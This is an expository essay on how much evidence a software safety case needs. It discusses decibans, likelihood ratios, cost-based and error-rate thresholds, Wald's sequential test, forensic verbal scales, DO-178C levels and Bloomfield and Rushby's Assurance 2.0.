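| | Weight on its own | Weight after the other leg |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 28.3 | 0.2 |
| Proof | 8.5 | −19.6 |

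Whichever leg comes first, the total is about 8.7 decibans. Adding the two weights in the first column would give 36.8.

The proof changes from favourable to unfavourable because this assessor thought that only about 1% of programs were perfect. Almost no imperfect program could pass the proof if the specification were correct, but any program would pass if it were wrong. A successful proof therefore raises the probability of a wrong specification from 0.03% to nearly 4%. For somebody with no test results, this increase is outweighed because the proof also rules out most ordinary faults. For somebody who has seen the tests rule out those faults already, the proof adds little except doubt about the specification, and therefore about the oracle that judged the tests.

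Littlewood and Wright concede that real experts are unlikely to hold some of the beliefs in this case, and they take no position on how often such reversals happen in practice. They had not expected the reversals when they built the model, and they warn against trusting a belief network's output without understanding how it arises. The weaker conclusion, that a second leg may add much less support than it would provide on its own, does not depend on such unusual beliefs.

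### More birds

Good's black raven is a simpler case of seemingly favourable evidence that lowers confidence, because it provides 10 decibans against the claim that all ravens are black. Picking a bird that is not a raven provides about 0.004 decibans for the claim, because it is very slightly more probable in the world with only 100 ravens, where the claim is true. Roughly 2,600 such birds cancel out one black raven. If somebody picked 10,000 birds at random, returning each one before picking the next, and found a single raven, which was black, the total would be about 29 decibans in favour of the claim.

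Bloomfield and Rushby advise assessors to follow the philosopher Jean Nicod's rule that only observations of ravens should affect our belief about the colour of ravens. This is reasonable if it means preferring direct evidence, but in Good's example, following the rule would mean ignoring the 9,999 birds that reverse the conclusion.

### Selective reporting

A team that reports only its favourable results can make almost any claim look well supported. Good describes a theorem of Turing's that helps to explain why. If a claim is false, the likelihood ratio in its favour, averaged over all possible results, is exactly 1. With Good's die, a six doubles the odds that the die is loaded, and any other result multiplies them by 4/5. If the die is fair, the average is 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 4/5 = 1. If the team reported only the sixes, the average would be 2 even though the die is fair.

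Suppose someone throws a fair die 60 times and gets ten sixes. The sixes provide 30 decibans of evidence that the die is loaded, and the other throws provide about 48 against it, so an observer who began at even odds should give odds of about 70 to 1 that the die is fair. If the observer heard only about the sixes, and didn't know that the other throws had been left out, they would give odds of 1,000 to 1 that it is loaded.

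As with Wald's bombers, an assessor has to ask how the data came to be selected. If the assessor suspects that the team submitted only favourable results, the evidence to weigh is that the team had at least one to report. Suppose a team ran five independent tests, each of which a faulty system passes one time in three and a correct system always passes, and submitted one pass. If the team had run only one test, a pass would have a likelihood ratio of 3. But a faulty system has an 87% chance of passing at least one of the five, so the submitted pass has a ratio of only 1.15, or 0.6 decibans. The four missing results matter much more than the submitted one, because a single failure among them would refute the claim.

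A team can submit a summary instead of every log file. Good suggests that a summary tells "the whole truth" if it gives the same weight of evidence as the full record for every pair of hypotheses under consideration. For independent tests of equal quality, the summary needs both the number of passes and the number of failures, but nothing more. An assessor can check for omissions if the team lists its planned tests before running them and then accounts for each one.

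### One threshold for each item or for all the evidence

In Assurance 2.0, the threshold applies to the step from evidence to a useful claim. If that step uses several items of evidence that are not independent, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest combining them first, for instance with a belief network, and then calculating the confirmation measure. The threshold therefore applies to all the evidence for a claim together, not to each item.

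It is better to apply the threshold to the combined evidence than to each item. With a threshold of 10 decibans for each item, a team would have to discard three independent analyses worth 5 decibans each, although together they provide 15. A threshold for each item can also be too lenient. In Littlewood and Wright's last case, the tests alone provide 28.3 decibans and pass easily, but the tests and the proof together provide only 8.7 and fall short.

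The drawback is that a team can reach the threshold by adding up many weak items. Twenty items worth 1 deciban each total 20 decibans, a likelihood ratio of 100, but a deciban is about the smallest weight that Good thinks people can perceive. To allow for this imprecision, Good proposes treating each uncertain weight as normally distributed. If each of the twenty has a standard deviation of 1 deciban and the errors are independent, the total has a standard deviation of about 4.5 decibans. However, the true total is zero if one optimistic assessor has overrated every item by a deciban.

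A team can guard against this by estimating each item's weight given the items it has already counted, and by recalculating the total assuming that something the items share is broken. If the oracle in the earlier example is broken, test passes add no weight, however many there are. If the team had replaced the second test with static analysis, it would still have 7 decibans of evidence with the oracle broken.

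## Calculating a threshold from required confidence, costs and error rates

The acceptance threshold determines whether 7 decibans of evidence are enough. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest finding the threshold through numerical experiments, and advise assessors not to treat it as a rigid criterion. These experiments can show which claims a given threshold would accept, but to choose a threshold, a team also has to know how confident it needs to be, how serious a mistake would be, or how often it can tolerate one.

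### From the required confidence

By Bayes' theorem, the smallest likelihood ratio that gives the required confidence is

minimum likelihood ratio = required posterior odds / prior odds

If a team wants to be 99% confident in a claim, it needs posterior odds of 99 to 1. How much evidence that takes depends on where the team starts:

| Prior | Prior odds | Minimum likelihood ratio | In decibans |
|---|---|---|---|
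| 0.01 | 1 to 99 | 9,801 | 39.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 99 | 20.0 |
| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 11 | 10.4 |
| 0.985 | 66 to 1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

To reach 99% confidence, an assessor who starts at 98.5%, about the prior in Bloomfield and Rushby's testing network, needs very little evidence, while one who starts at 1% needs a likelihood ratio of nearly 10,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* states this idea as the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Evidence with a weight of 7 decibans, a likelihood ratio of 5, is enough only for a team that was already at least 95.2% confident.

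The encyclopedia also notes that priors are often vague, and that people can sometimes put bounds on a likelihood ratio when they can't give an exact value. Bounds may be enough for a team to make a decision. If the team can only say that its prior is between 0.8 and 0.95, the minimum likelihood ratio ranges from about 25 for a prior of 0.8 to about 5 for a prior of 0.95. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 30 then passes for any prior in that range, and evidence with a ratio of at most 4 fails.

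### From the costs of a mistake

Somebody still has to justify the figure of 99%. One way is to compare the cost of accepting a false claim, *a*, with the cost of rejecting a true one, *r*. Both are extra costs compared with making the right decision. If the posterior probability of the claim is *p*, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × a, and rejecting it has an expected cost of p × r. Accepting is cheaper when

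p / (1 − p) > a / r

The posterior odds that a component is good must therefore exceed the cost of wrongly accepting it divided by the cost of needlessly replacing it. Suppose that wrongly accepting a component would cost £20 million on average, and needlessly replacing a good one would cost £200,000. The ratio is 100, so the team should accept the component only if it is more than 99% confident that the component is good. If the prior probability is 0.9, the evidence must have a likelihood ratio above 100/9, or about 11.

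Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, illustrates the rule with a skater who thinks the ice on a lake is four times as likely to hold as to break. If falling in is as bad as skating is good, the skater should try the ice. If falling in is five times as bad, the skater should stay off. Jeffrey observes that the skater either falls in or doesn't, even though belief comes in degrees. Similarly, a team may be only partly confident in a claim, but once it accepts the claim as a premise, it relies on it fully.

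The cost of wrongly accepting a claim is harder to estimate when the claim is several steps away from an accident, as it is with unreachable code. If one false claim in 1,000 led to an accident costing £1 billion, the average cost of accepting a false claim would be £1 million. Rejection is seldom final, since the team can usually collect more evidence. If another round of analysis costs £50,000, the ratio of the two costs is 20 and the required confidence is about 95%. A more dangerous use of the same software would raise the ratio, which is a reason for standards to require more assurance for more critical systems.

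Some statisticians would rather not rely on a prior. Jeffrey describes an alternative, Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which is to choose the policy with the smallest expected cost in the worst case. The rule can be extremely cautious. In Bloomfield and Rushby's testing network, an incorrect system passes its tests 33% of the time. If accepting an incorrect system costs 100 units and rejecting a correct one costs 1, accepting every system that passes has a worst-case expected cost of 33 units, while rejecting every system has a worst-case cost of 1. The minimax rule therefore favours rejecting every system, even though the odds are 197 to 1 that a system that passes is correct. Jeffrey thinks maximum caution is sometimes wise, but says we lack an account of when.

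### Who should set the costs

No amount of evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be, which is an ethical question. We should want more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. Rudner applied it to the strength of evidence as well as to probability, so it still applies when a team sets its threshold in decibans.

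Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose tests show that a batch of polio vaccine probably contains no active virus. The probability may be high enough for a vet who wants to inoculate a pet monkey, but too low for a doctor who wants to inoculate a child. If the scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis, the answer will be wrong for one of them. Using the strictest threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the vet would then have to do without a vaccine that was good enough for the monkey. Jeffrey wants the scientist to report the probability and let the doctor and the vet decide.

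Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.99 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.99, and so still makes a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either. Jeffrey admitted that his view had serious difficulties. One was that it looks nothing like ordinary science, since physics books list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving a degree of confirmation.

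*Inductive Risk* quotes a later version of the argument by the philosopher Heather Douglas, who wants scientists to weigh the possible consequences of error and set the burden of proof accordingly. But *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* (Henschen, 2021) argues that Douglas and others have refuted neither Jeffrey nor the philosopher Isaac Levi, who objected that the argument fails to distinguish decisions about how to act from decisions about what to believe.

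Levi's objection matters little for a safety case, because people accept the claims in one in order to decide whether to use a system. Jeffrey's objection is also weaker here than in pure science, since a safety case covers a stated use and its authors can work out the consequences of a mistake. Jeffrey's objection applies again when a team reuses somebody else's evidence. If the maker of a warehouse robot has accepted that a program has no unreachable code, a team that wants to put the program in an aircraft can't rely on that verdict. The team needs the two likelihoods so that it can apply its own prior and threshold.

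Forensic scientists disagree about whether an expert can give a likelihood ratio to a separate decision maker to use. Lund and Iyer claimed that decision theory covers only personal decisions and does not support this practice. Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018) criticise that claim in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*. In safety work, the likelihood ratio often depends on which faults the expert considers most likely, so anyone who adopts the ratio also adopts some of the expert's beliefs. The expert should therefore state those beliefs.

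The development team should not choose the cost ratio alone. The team bears the cost of needless rejections, while other people may suffer most of the harm from an accident, so a team that counts only its own losses will set the threshold too low. The dutyholder could propose a ratio and the regulator could challenge it, but only if somebody writes it down. Rudner warned that scientists who make such value judgements unconsciously leave part of their method uncontrolled.

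### From tolerable error rates

People who can't agree on costs may still agree on how often they could tolerate each kind of mistake. Let α be the probability of accepting the claim if it is false, and β the probability of rejecting it if it is true. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced a test that works from these two numbers. After each observation, the team recalculates the likelihood ratio for all the results so far. It accepts the claim if the ratio reaches an upper limit, rejects it if the ratio falls to a lower limit, and otherwise continues. The limits are approximately

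upper limit = (1 − β) / α

lower limit = β / (1 − α)

If the upper limit is A, every series of results that ends in acceptance is at least A times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. The same must hold for the total probability of acceptance, which is 1 − β if the claim is true and α if it is false, so the upper limit is set at (1 − β)/α. For α = 1% and β = 5%, the upper limit is 95, or 19.8 decibans, and the lower limit is about 0.05, or −13 decibans.

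Suppose correct systems pass every test and faulty systems pass each test one time in three, independently. The likelihood ratio is 81 after four passes and 243 after five. If the threshold is between these values, the team accepts the system after five passes and rejects it at the first failure. The team needs about 1.5 tests on average to decide on a faulty system. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates as low as those of Wald's sequential test needs fewer observations on average.

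A faulty system passes all five tests only one time in 243, or 0.4%, which is well below the 1% the team would tolerate. The rate is lower because the fifth pass raised the likelihood ratio from 81 to 243, far past the limit of 95. Fischer and Ramdas (2024) explain in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* that such jumps are why Wald's limits are only approximate. The actual rate of false acceptance can be as high as α/(1 − β), which is 1.05% in this example, although the two error rates together can't exceed α + β. A team that wants a guarantee for each rate can use 1/α and β as its limits. Here that raises the upper limit from 95 to 100, a difference of 0.2 decibans, which is too small to matter when the likelihoods come from human judgement.

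A high upper limit protects against false claims partly by making more results inconclusive. *A tutorial on Bayes Factor Design Analysis using an informed prior* considers experiments with ten participants in each group and no real effect. With limits of 10 and 1/10, the evidence is inconclusive more than 99% of the time. A team should therefore check before testing whether its tests could reach the threshold. In Bloomfield and Rushby's network, passing the tests provides 4.7 decibans of evidence, so a team with a threshold of 10 decibans would know in advance that it needed other evidence too.

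### How often false claims pass

The limit of 1/α follows from Turing's theorem that the likelihood ratio in favour of a false claim averages 1. Sekulovski, Marsman and Wagenmakers (2024) give a short proof in *A Good check on the Bayes factor*. If the claim is false, the average is the sum of each possible ratio, P(E|C)/P(E|¬C), multiplied by the probability of that result, P(E|¬C). Each product equals P(E|C), and these probabilities add up to 1 over all possible results.

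If a false claim had more than a 1% chance of getting a likelihood ratio of 100 or more, those results alone would push the average above 1. The same reasoning applies to any number *k*:

P(likelihood ratio ≥ k | ¬C) ≤ 1/k

*ALL-IN meta-analysis* (2021) quotes the statistician Richard Royall's summary that "strong evidence cannot be misleading very often".

A stronger result, Ville's inequality, applies to the likelihood ratio at every point as evidence accumulates. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) uses it to monitor a model in use, where the chance of a false alarm is at most 1/k no matter when or why the monitoring stops. A safety team could likewise keep testing until the ratio reached 100, and a false claim would have at most a 1% chance of ever reaching it. In Wald's test, by contrast, the team specifies its stopping rule beforehand, as *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid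 inference* (2022) explains. The drawback of being able to stop at any time, according to *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026), is that the actual error rate can be appreciably lower than the bound, so the team may do more testing than it needs to.

The bound requires the counterclaim to give each result a single definite probability. Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen (2019), in *Safe Testing*, show that it generally fails if the counterclaim covers several possibilities that give a result different probabilities, as "this program is faulty" does. Suppose again that half of all faulty programs have an obvious fault that every test reveals, and half have a subtle fault that each test misses two times in three. Ten passes then have a likelihood ratio of 115. Only 0.9% of all faulty programs pass ten tests, but 1.7% of those with a subtle fault do, which is above the 1%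 limit that a threshold of 100 seems to set.

Grünwald and his co-authors prove that there is always a ratio that keeps the bound for every possibility under the counterclaim. In this example, the team can compare the claim with the subtle fault alone. Each pass then has a ratio of 1.5, so the team needs twelve passes instead of ten to reach 100.

The likelihoods must also be right. Suppose faulty systems pass each test two times in three, but the team believes they pass one time in three. After five passes, the team will calculate a ratio of 243, although 13% of faulty systems pass all five tests. The bound is also unreliable if the team leaves out unfavourable results.

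*Errors in Statistical Inference Under Model Misspecification* examines what happens when neither hypothesis is true. In its example, one hypothesis gives an event a probability of 0.75 and the other gives it 0.5. The true value is 0.65, which is slightly closer to 0.75 by the paper's measure. A conventional test adjusts its threshold to the sample size to keep α at 5%, and with enough data it is almost certain to reject 0.75 in favour of 0.5. With a fixed threshold on the likelihood ratio, the chance of strong evidence for 0.5 rises at first and then falls to zero as the sample grows.

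This favours fixed thresholds, but choosing the hypothesis closer to the true value may not be enough for safety. If a sensor must detect at least 75% of obstacles but detects only 65%, a large sample would provide strong evidence for 75% over 50%, even though the sensor is inadequate. The team should instead compare the claim with the nearest unacceptable value.

An error rate in a conventional statistical report is not a likelihood ratio. Such reports usually give a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no effect. *On the relation between likelihood ratios and p-values for testing success probabilities* (2024) finds that in coin tossing a p-value of 0.05 can't correspond to a likelihood ratio above 6.8, or about 8 decibans. Treating it as a likelihood ratio of 20, or 13 decibans, would therefore overstate the evidence.

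*The Concept of Statistical Evidence* (2024) objects that the choice of α is arbitrary, and that error-rate methods arguably solve the problem of when to accept or reject a hypothesis rather than measure evidence. A safety team has to accept or reject claims, so only the first objection is a problem for it. The team can make the choice of α less arbitrary by basing it on costs and priors. With a cost ratio of 100, the minimum likelihood ratio is 100 for a prior of 0.5, 11 for a prior of 0.9, and 9,900 for a prior of 0.01. If the team sets each threshold at 1/α, the corresponding error rates are 1%, 9% and 0.01%, so using 1% for every claim would ignore the differences between priors.

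### Requiring both a posterior and a weight

A limit on how often false claims pass does not limit the share of accepted claims that are false. Suppose a team examines 10,000 claims, of which 1% are true, with a test that passes every true claim and 1% of false ones. It will accept all 100 true claims and 99 false ones.

A team can guard against this by requiring both a minimum posterior and a minimum weight. The following invented claims show how the rule works with thresholds of 0.99 and 10 decibans:

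| Prior | Likelihood ratio | Weight in decibans | Posterior | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.985 | 3 | 4.8 | 0.995 | Too little weight |
| 0.01 | 100 | 20 | 0.50 | Posterior too low |
| 0.5 | 50 | 17 | 0.98 | Posterior too low |
| 0.9 | 20 | 13 | 0.994 | Accepted |

A threshold on weight alone would let the team accept as a premise the claim that had a prior of 0.01, even though the claim is as likely to be false as true given the evidence.

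The double threshold is hard to justify by costs. If the team trusts its prior, the posterior alone determines whether accepting the claim has a lower expected cost than rejecting it, so the extra requirement can only make decisions worse. For example, a claim may have a probability of 99.9% before testing and 99.97% after a test worth 5 decibans. Under the rule, the team would have to reject it for lack of weight, which makes little sense if the 99.9% is well founded.

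The best reason to require a minimum weight is that other people may not share the team's prior. If the team requires a posterior of 0.99 and a weight of at least 10 decibans, evidence that meets both requirements would also bring somebody who began only 91% confident to at least 99%. A minimum of 20 decibans would do the same for somebody who began at about 50%. A team can therefore choose its minimum weight by deciding how sceptical a reader the evidence has to convince.

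Even then, the result depends on what the team counts as evidence. Suppose an assessor is 50% confident in a program before learning anything about it. The record of how it was developed has a likelihood ratio of 66, and its tests then have a ratio of 3. If the team counts both as evidence, the weight is 23 decibans. If it includes the development record in the prior, the weight is less than 5 decibans, although the posterior is the same. The team should decide what counts as evidence before it calculates anything, or it can move evidence out of the prior until the claim passes.

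Any sharp threshold also separates cases that are almost identical. If the threshold is 10 decibans, evidence worth 9.9 fails and evidence worth 10.1 passes, although no assessor can judge weight that finely. Bloomfield and Rushby's advice against a rigid criterion is sensible, provided that assessors explain why they accept any claim that falls just short. The rule also does not ensure that many accepted claims are likely to be true together.

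### Why a threshold does not carry over to another measure

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest looking for a suitable threshold for Keynes's measure, and then for a measure such as Good's. The two measures need different thresholds, and a fixed threshold for Keynes's measure may be impossible to reach. Evidence can't raise a probability above 1, so Keynes's measure cannot exceed −log P(C), and the Eells measure cannot exceed 1 − P(C). With a prior of 0.9, even proof of the claim gives only 0.046 on Keynes's measure and 0.1 on the Eells measure. A threshold of 0.2 on the Eells measure would rule out accepting any claim with a prior above 0.8.

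Measures with a maximum of 1 also need separate thresholds. A Kemeny–Oppenheim value of 0.9 always corresponds to a likelihood ratio of (1 + 0.9)/(1 − 0.9), which is 19. For the other measures, the likelihood ratio needed to score 0.9 depends on the prior:

| Prior | Kemeny–Oppenheim | Z | Shogenji | Eells | Keynes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19 | 901 | 169 | 1,001 | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 19 | 19 | 13.9 | Impossible | Impossible |
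| 0.9 | 19 | 11 | 10.5 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 0.985 | 19 | 10.1 | 10.1 | Impossible | Impossible |

A team that switches measures has to recalculate its threshold and state the base of any logarithm. A value of 3 on Good's measure means a likelihood ratio of 1,000 in base 10, about 20 with natural logarithms, and about 2 in decibans.

### How much the result depends on the estimates

Suppose that a correct system is certain to pass its tests and that the team requires a posterior of 99%. The posterior after a pass depends on the prior and on how often a faulty system passes:

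| Prior | Faulty systems pass 1% of the time | 5% of the time | 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 99.8% | 98.8% | 97.6% |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| 0.95 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.5% |

An assessor who estimates a prior of 0.9 and a pass rate of 5% for faulty systems will accept the claim. The claim falls short of the threshold if the pass rate is really 10% or the prior should have been 0.8. The probability that a correct system passes matters much less. Lowering it from 100% to 90% reduces the weight of evidence by only half a deciban, while doubling the pass rate for faulty systems reduces it by 3 decibans.

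An error of one percentage point in the pass rate for faulty systems matters more when the evidence is supposed to be very strong. If the rate is 6% instead of 5%, the likelihood ratio falls from 20 to about 17, but if it is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio falls from 100 to 50. If there is even a 1% chance that a faulty system has a broken oracle, the ratio can't exceed 100, however many tests the team runs.

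The team can work out how often faulty systems would have to pass the tests to change its decision, so it doesn't have to defend an exact estimate. With a prior of 0.9, it needs a likelihood ratio of at least 11, so it can accept the claim if faulty systems pass no more than 9.1% of the time. It could check this by planting faults in copies of the software. If the tests caught all 32 independently planted faults, the team could rule out a pass rate above 9.1% with 95% statistical confidence. Someone with a prior of 0.5 needs a likelihood ratio of 99, so the tests would have to catch about 300 planted faults without missing any. In both cases, the planted faults must be as hard to find as real ones.

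## Thresholds set by convention, by standards and by judgement

Teams that can't agree on priors, costs or error rates still have to decide how much evidence is enough. Statisticians and forensic scientists have divided the likelihood ratio into bands with names such as "strong", and a safety team could adopt these bands. Industrial standards specify what work developers should do at each level of risk. Assurance 2.0 relies on the judgement of the people who build and assess the case.

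### Bands for research

The best-known bands come from the British geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys (not the Jeffrey of the polio vaccine example), who wanted to compare scientific theories. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, explain that he used steps of half a unit on the base-10 logarithmic scale, or 5 decibans. He called evidence below 5 decibans "not worth more than a bare mention" and evidence above 20 decibans "decisive".

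Kass and Raftery prefer twice the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, because statisticians already use that scale for other tests. Their boundaries of 2, 6 and 10 correspond to ratios of about 3, 20 and 150. They require a ratio of 20 instead of 10 before calling evidence strong. The only reason they give for their categories is that these seem appropriate in their experience.

The boundaries on both scales are round numbers on a convenient logarithmic scale, and nobody derived them from costs or error rates. Kass and Raftery themselves call the bands a rough description of standards of evidence in science, not a calibration. People can test what a probability means by betting on it, but no bet shows that a likelihood ratio of 10 is "strong".

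In Bloomfield and Rushby's testing network, passing the tests has a likelihood ratio of 2.98. Both scales rate that as barely worth mentioning, and both rate failing the tests as strong evidence against the system. The scales disagree about a ratio of 15, which is "strong" for Jeffreys but only "positive" for Kass and Raftery. According to StatLect's *Jeffreys scale*, Lee and Wagenmakers later renamed Jeffreys's bands, changing "decisive" to "extreme" for evidence above 100. The new name is better for safety work, because a ratio of 100 has to be combined with a prior before it can support a decision.

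### Bands for courts

Forensic scientists have to tell courts how strongly a fibre or a footprint supports one account of events over another. In 2015, the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) issued a guideline that bases such reports on the likelihood ratio. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) describes a plan to bring the approach to nearly sixty European laboratories. The institute had used it since 2010.

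Examiners usually report the result in words, so the guideline pairs each phrase with a range of likelihood ratios:

| Scale | Bands for the likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Jeffreys, with two bands merged | 1 to 3.2 bare mention; 3.2 to 10 substantial; 10 to 100 strong; over 100 decisive |
| Kass and Raftery | 1 to 3 bare mention; 3 to 20 positive; 20 to 150 strong; over 150 very strong |
| ENFSI | 2 to 10 weak; 10 to 100 moderate; 100 to 1,000 moderately strong; 1,000 to 10,000 strong; 10,000 to 1,000,000 very strong; over 1,000,000 extremely strong |

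"Strong" evidence therefore starts at 10, 20 or 1,000, depending on whose scale one uses. SWGDAM, the American working group on DNA analysis methods, describes verbal scales as conventions reached by consensus. It wants a single scale so that the same words stand for the same numbers in every laboratory. Consistency is a good reason to agree on a scale, but it doesn't favour any particular set of boundaries.

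Some experts give numbers instead. The University of Dundee's *Communicating uncertainty* has an example in which fibres provide 50 times more support for the view that an activity took place in the living room than for the view that it took place in the bedroom. An expert who is less sure can give a range, such as 10 to 100 times, which is the "moderate" band in the ENFSI guideline.

The Forensic Science Regulator's newer guidance for England and Wales, *Forensic science activities* (2026), keeps the likelihood ratio, which experts may express in numbers or words. Experts should also explain that their findings can be more probable under one account without that account being the more likely one. The court, which has all the other evidence, decides which account is true.

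### Why the bands are a poor guide to safety decisions

In a trial, a forensic expert reports the weight of the evidence and the court reaches the verdict. A safety assessor has to judge the weight and then decide whether to accept the claim, and the bands help only with judging the weight.

Kass and Raftery mention the forensic scientist Ian Evett's argument that forensic evidence alone should be conclusive in a criminal trial only if it brings the odds of guilt to at least 1,000 to 1. They contrast this with Jeffreys's figure of 100. But Evett's figure is for posterior odds and Jeffreys's is for a likelihood ratio, and the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio only if guilt and innocence were equally probable beforehand. If the odds of guilt started at 1 to 1,000, the evidence would need a likelihood ratio of a million to meet Evett's standard.

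Safety claims have the same problem. If wrongly accepting a claim is 100 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the start of Jeffreys's "strong" band is about right for a claim with a prior probability of 0.9 and almost a thousand times too low for one with a prior probability of 0.01. A team that required "strong" evidence in ENFSI's sense would ask for far more than the first claim needs.

Ratios in the thousands are also much harder to justify in engineering than in DNA analysis, where laboratories have data on how common a genetic profile is. A safety assessor would have to show that fewer than one faulty system in 1,000 would produce the same evidence. If there is even a 1% chance that the oracle is broken, tests can never provide more than moderate support on the ENFSI scale.

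A named scale is still useful for reporting, as long as readers can see the numbers behind the names. A developer who writes "strong evidence (at least 10 decibans)" gives the reader a definite minimum, whereas "strong evidence" alone could mean anything from 10 to 30 decibans.

### How safety standards raise the demand with the stakes

Safety standards take a different approach, in which developers first work out how much harm a failure could do and then follow the requirements for that level of risk. Bloomfield and Rushby mention three such schemes:

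| Standard | Covers | Levels, from most to least demanding |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Software in civil aircraft | Design Assurance Levels A to E |
| IEC 61508 | Programmable electronic systems | Safety Integrity Levels (SILs) 4 to 1 |
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | Automotive Safety Integrity Levels D to A |

The letters run in opposite directions, so an "A" is the most demanding level for an aircraft and the least demanding for a car.

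Under DO-178C, Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and Level E is for software whose failure would not affect safety. Rushby (2015), in *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, notes that the most critical software has to meet 71 objectives. Lower levels have fewer objectives, and some are easier to meet. Levels A to C require both high-level and detailed requirements, so that developers can check the code against the detailed requirements and the detailed requirements against the high-level ones. At Level D they may check the code directly against the high-level requirements, which is a larger step and harder to justify.

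At Levels A to C, developers must also measure how thoroughly their tests exercise the code. Level C requires the tests to run every statement, and Level B requires them to exercise both outcomes of every decision (branch or decision coverage). At Level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own (modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC).

For example, suppose a program should allow reverse thrust only if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has selected it, but a programmer typed "or" instead of "and". Two tests are enough for branch coverage, one with both conditions true and one with both false, and the faulty program passes both. MC/DC also requires tests in which only one condition is true. In the test where the pilot selects reverse thrust in the air, the faulty program would allow it, and a working oracle would report the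 error.

Stricter coverage makes a faulty program less likely to pass, which increases the likelihood ratio, but DO-178C doesn't specify how large that ratio should be. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 similarly recommend techniques more strongly at higher integrity levels. Some levels also have numerical targets for how often a system may fail, but these don't limit how doubtful the evidence may be.

A list of activities has advantages as a threshold. Developers know it before they start, auditors can check it, and nobody can quietly relax it when the results are poor. Civil aviation's excellent safety record also suggests that the practices work as a whole, though it does not show how much any single objective contributes.

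The drawback is that two projects can meet the same objective with evidence of very different weight. In Bloomfield and Rushby's testing network, the same tests provide 4.7 decibans, or 8.7 if the team first checks that the specification is testable. Both results would meet an objective that required only the tests. A developer who wants to replace a listed technique with a new one also can't show that the new one is equally convincing unless somebody estimates how convincing the old one was. In slides from a talk, Rushby (2017) similarly says that for lower levels of assurance we need some idea of what is lost and how much.

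### Graded demands in a safety case

Bloomfield and Rushby want even the less critical parts of a system to have sound arguments. To save money on those parts, a team may lower the threshold for evidence or weaken the claims, but it should not simply delete a subclaim, because the argument step that relies on it would no longer be deductive.

Changing the evidence can change which subclaims the argument needs. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, a team replaces static analysis with human inspection. It then has to argue that the reviewers are good at finding faults, rather than that the analysis tool is trustworthy.

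A team can also lower its claim and keep its confidence threshold. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine assessors who are 90% confident that a system meets SIL 3. With some extra modelling and assumptions, the same assessors might be 99% confident that it is better than SIL 2, which could be enough to accept the weaker claim. The team has to be open about the change, because high confidence that a system is better than SIL 2 doesn't make it safe enough if it needs SIL 3.

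### What Assurance 2.0 asks for instead of a number

Bloomfield and Rushby offer no numerical threshold. In 2020 they did not advocate numerical values for confirmation measures in most cases and thought that ratings such as "low" and "high" were enough. By 2024 they preferred a numerical or qualitative evaluation of a specific measure, but still didn't require one. They do require a written justification that considers how far the evidence supports the claim or distinguishes it from other possible claims. A team must use numbers only later, if it wants to calculate its confidence in the whole case from its confidence in each claim.

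Thinking about the counterclaim can improve a case without any arithmetic. For example, suppose an analyst argues that a system is reliable because it "passed N tests". An unreliable system could also pass N tests if the team kept testing and ignored the failures. The analyst therefore changes the measured claim to N successive tests without a failure, and no other failures.

Informal reasoning can also dismiss evidence that has some value. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a test oracle that a team validated thoroughly against the previous version of a system, whose requirements have since changed a little. They conclude that the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure is zero and that the evidence has no value. This is true for the requirements that changed, but the validation still helps to rule out an oracle that is wrong about the unchanged ones, so its weight for the claim that the oracle is sound should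 be more than zero. Rough estimates of the two likelihoods would have made this easier to notice.

In 2015, Rushby described two ways a team could decide whether to accept a claim. The first is to use a confirmation measure, which means rejecting some true claims in order to accept fewer false ones, much as a criminal court would rather acquit some guilty people than convict an innocent one. The second is to use the claim's probability, which gives better results on average but may mean accepting more false claims. Rushby thinks a person should make the final decision after considering several measures, and that nobody has to calculate them as long as people understand how they work.

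Numerical "what if" experiments are supposed to train this judgement. The team changes the probabilities in a model, sees which ones matter, and turns the lesson into a simple rule. In the testing network, the tests alone would fall short of a threshold of 7 decibans, but they would meet it after a good result on the testability check. A team that found this could adopt the rule "check the specification before testing" without calculating weights again. Rushby thinks similar reasoning may have shaped DO-178C. If so, the activities in the standard are based on a weighing of evidence that nobody wrote down.

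Clarissa/ASCE, the prototype software for Assurance 2.0, also leaves the decision to people. Users can attach confirmation measures to a piece of evidence and mark the step as "accepted" when they judge that the evidence's weight exceeds some threshold. The software treats reasoning steps higher up as sound unless somebody attaches a defeater. A reader of the finished case therefore can't tell from the diagram whether a reviewer approved a reasoning step or never looked at it.

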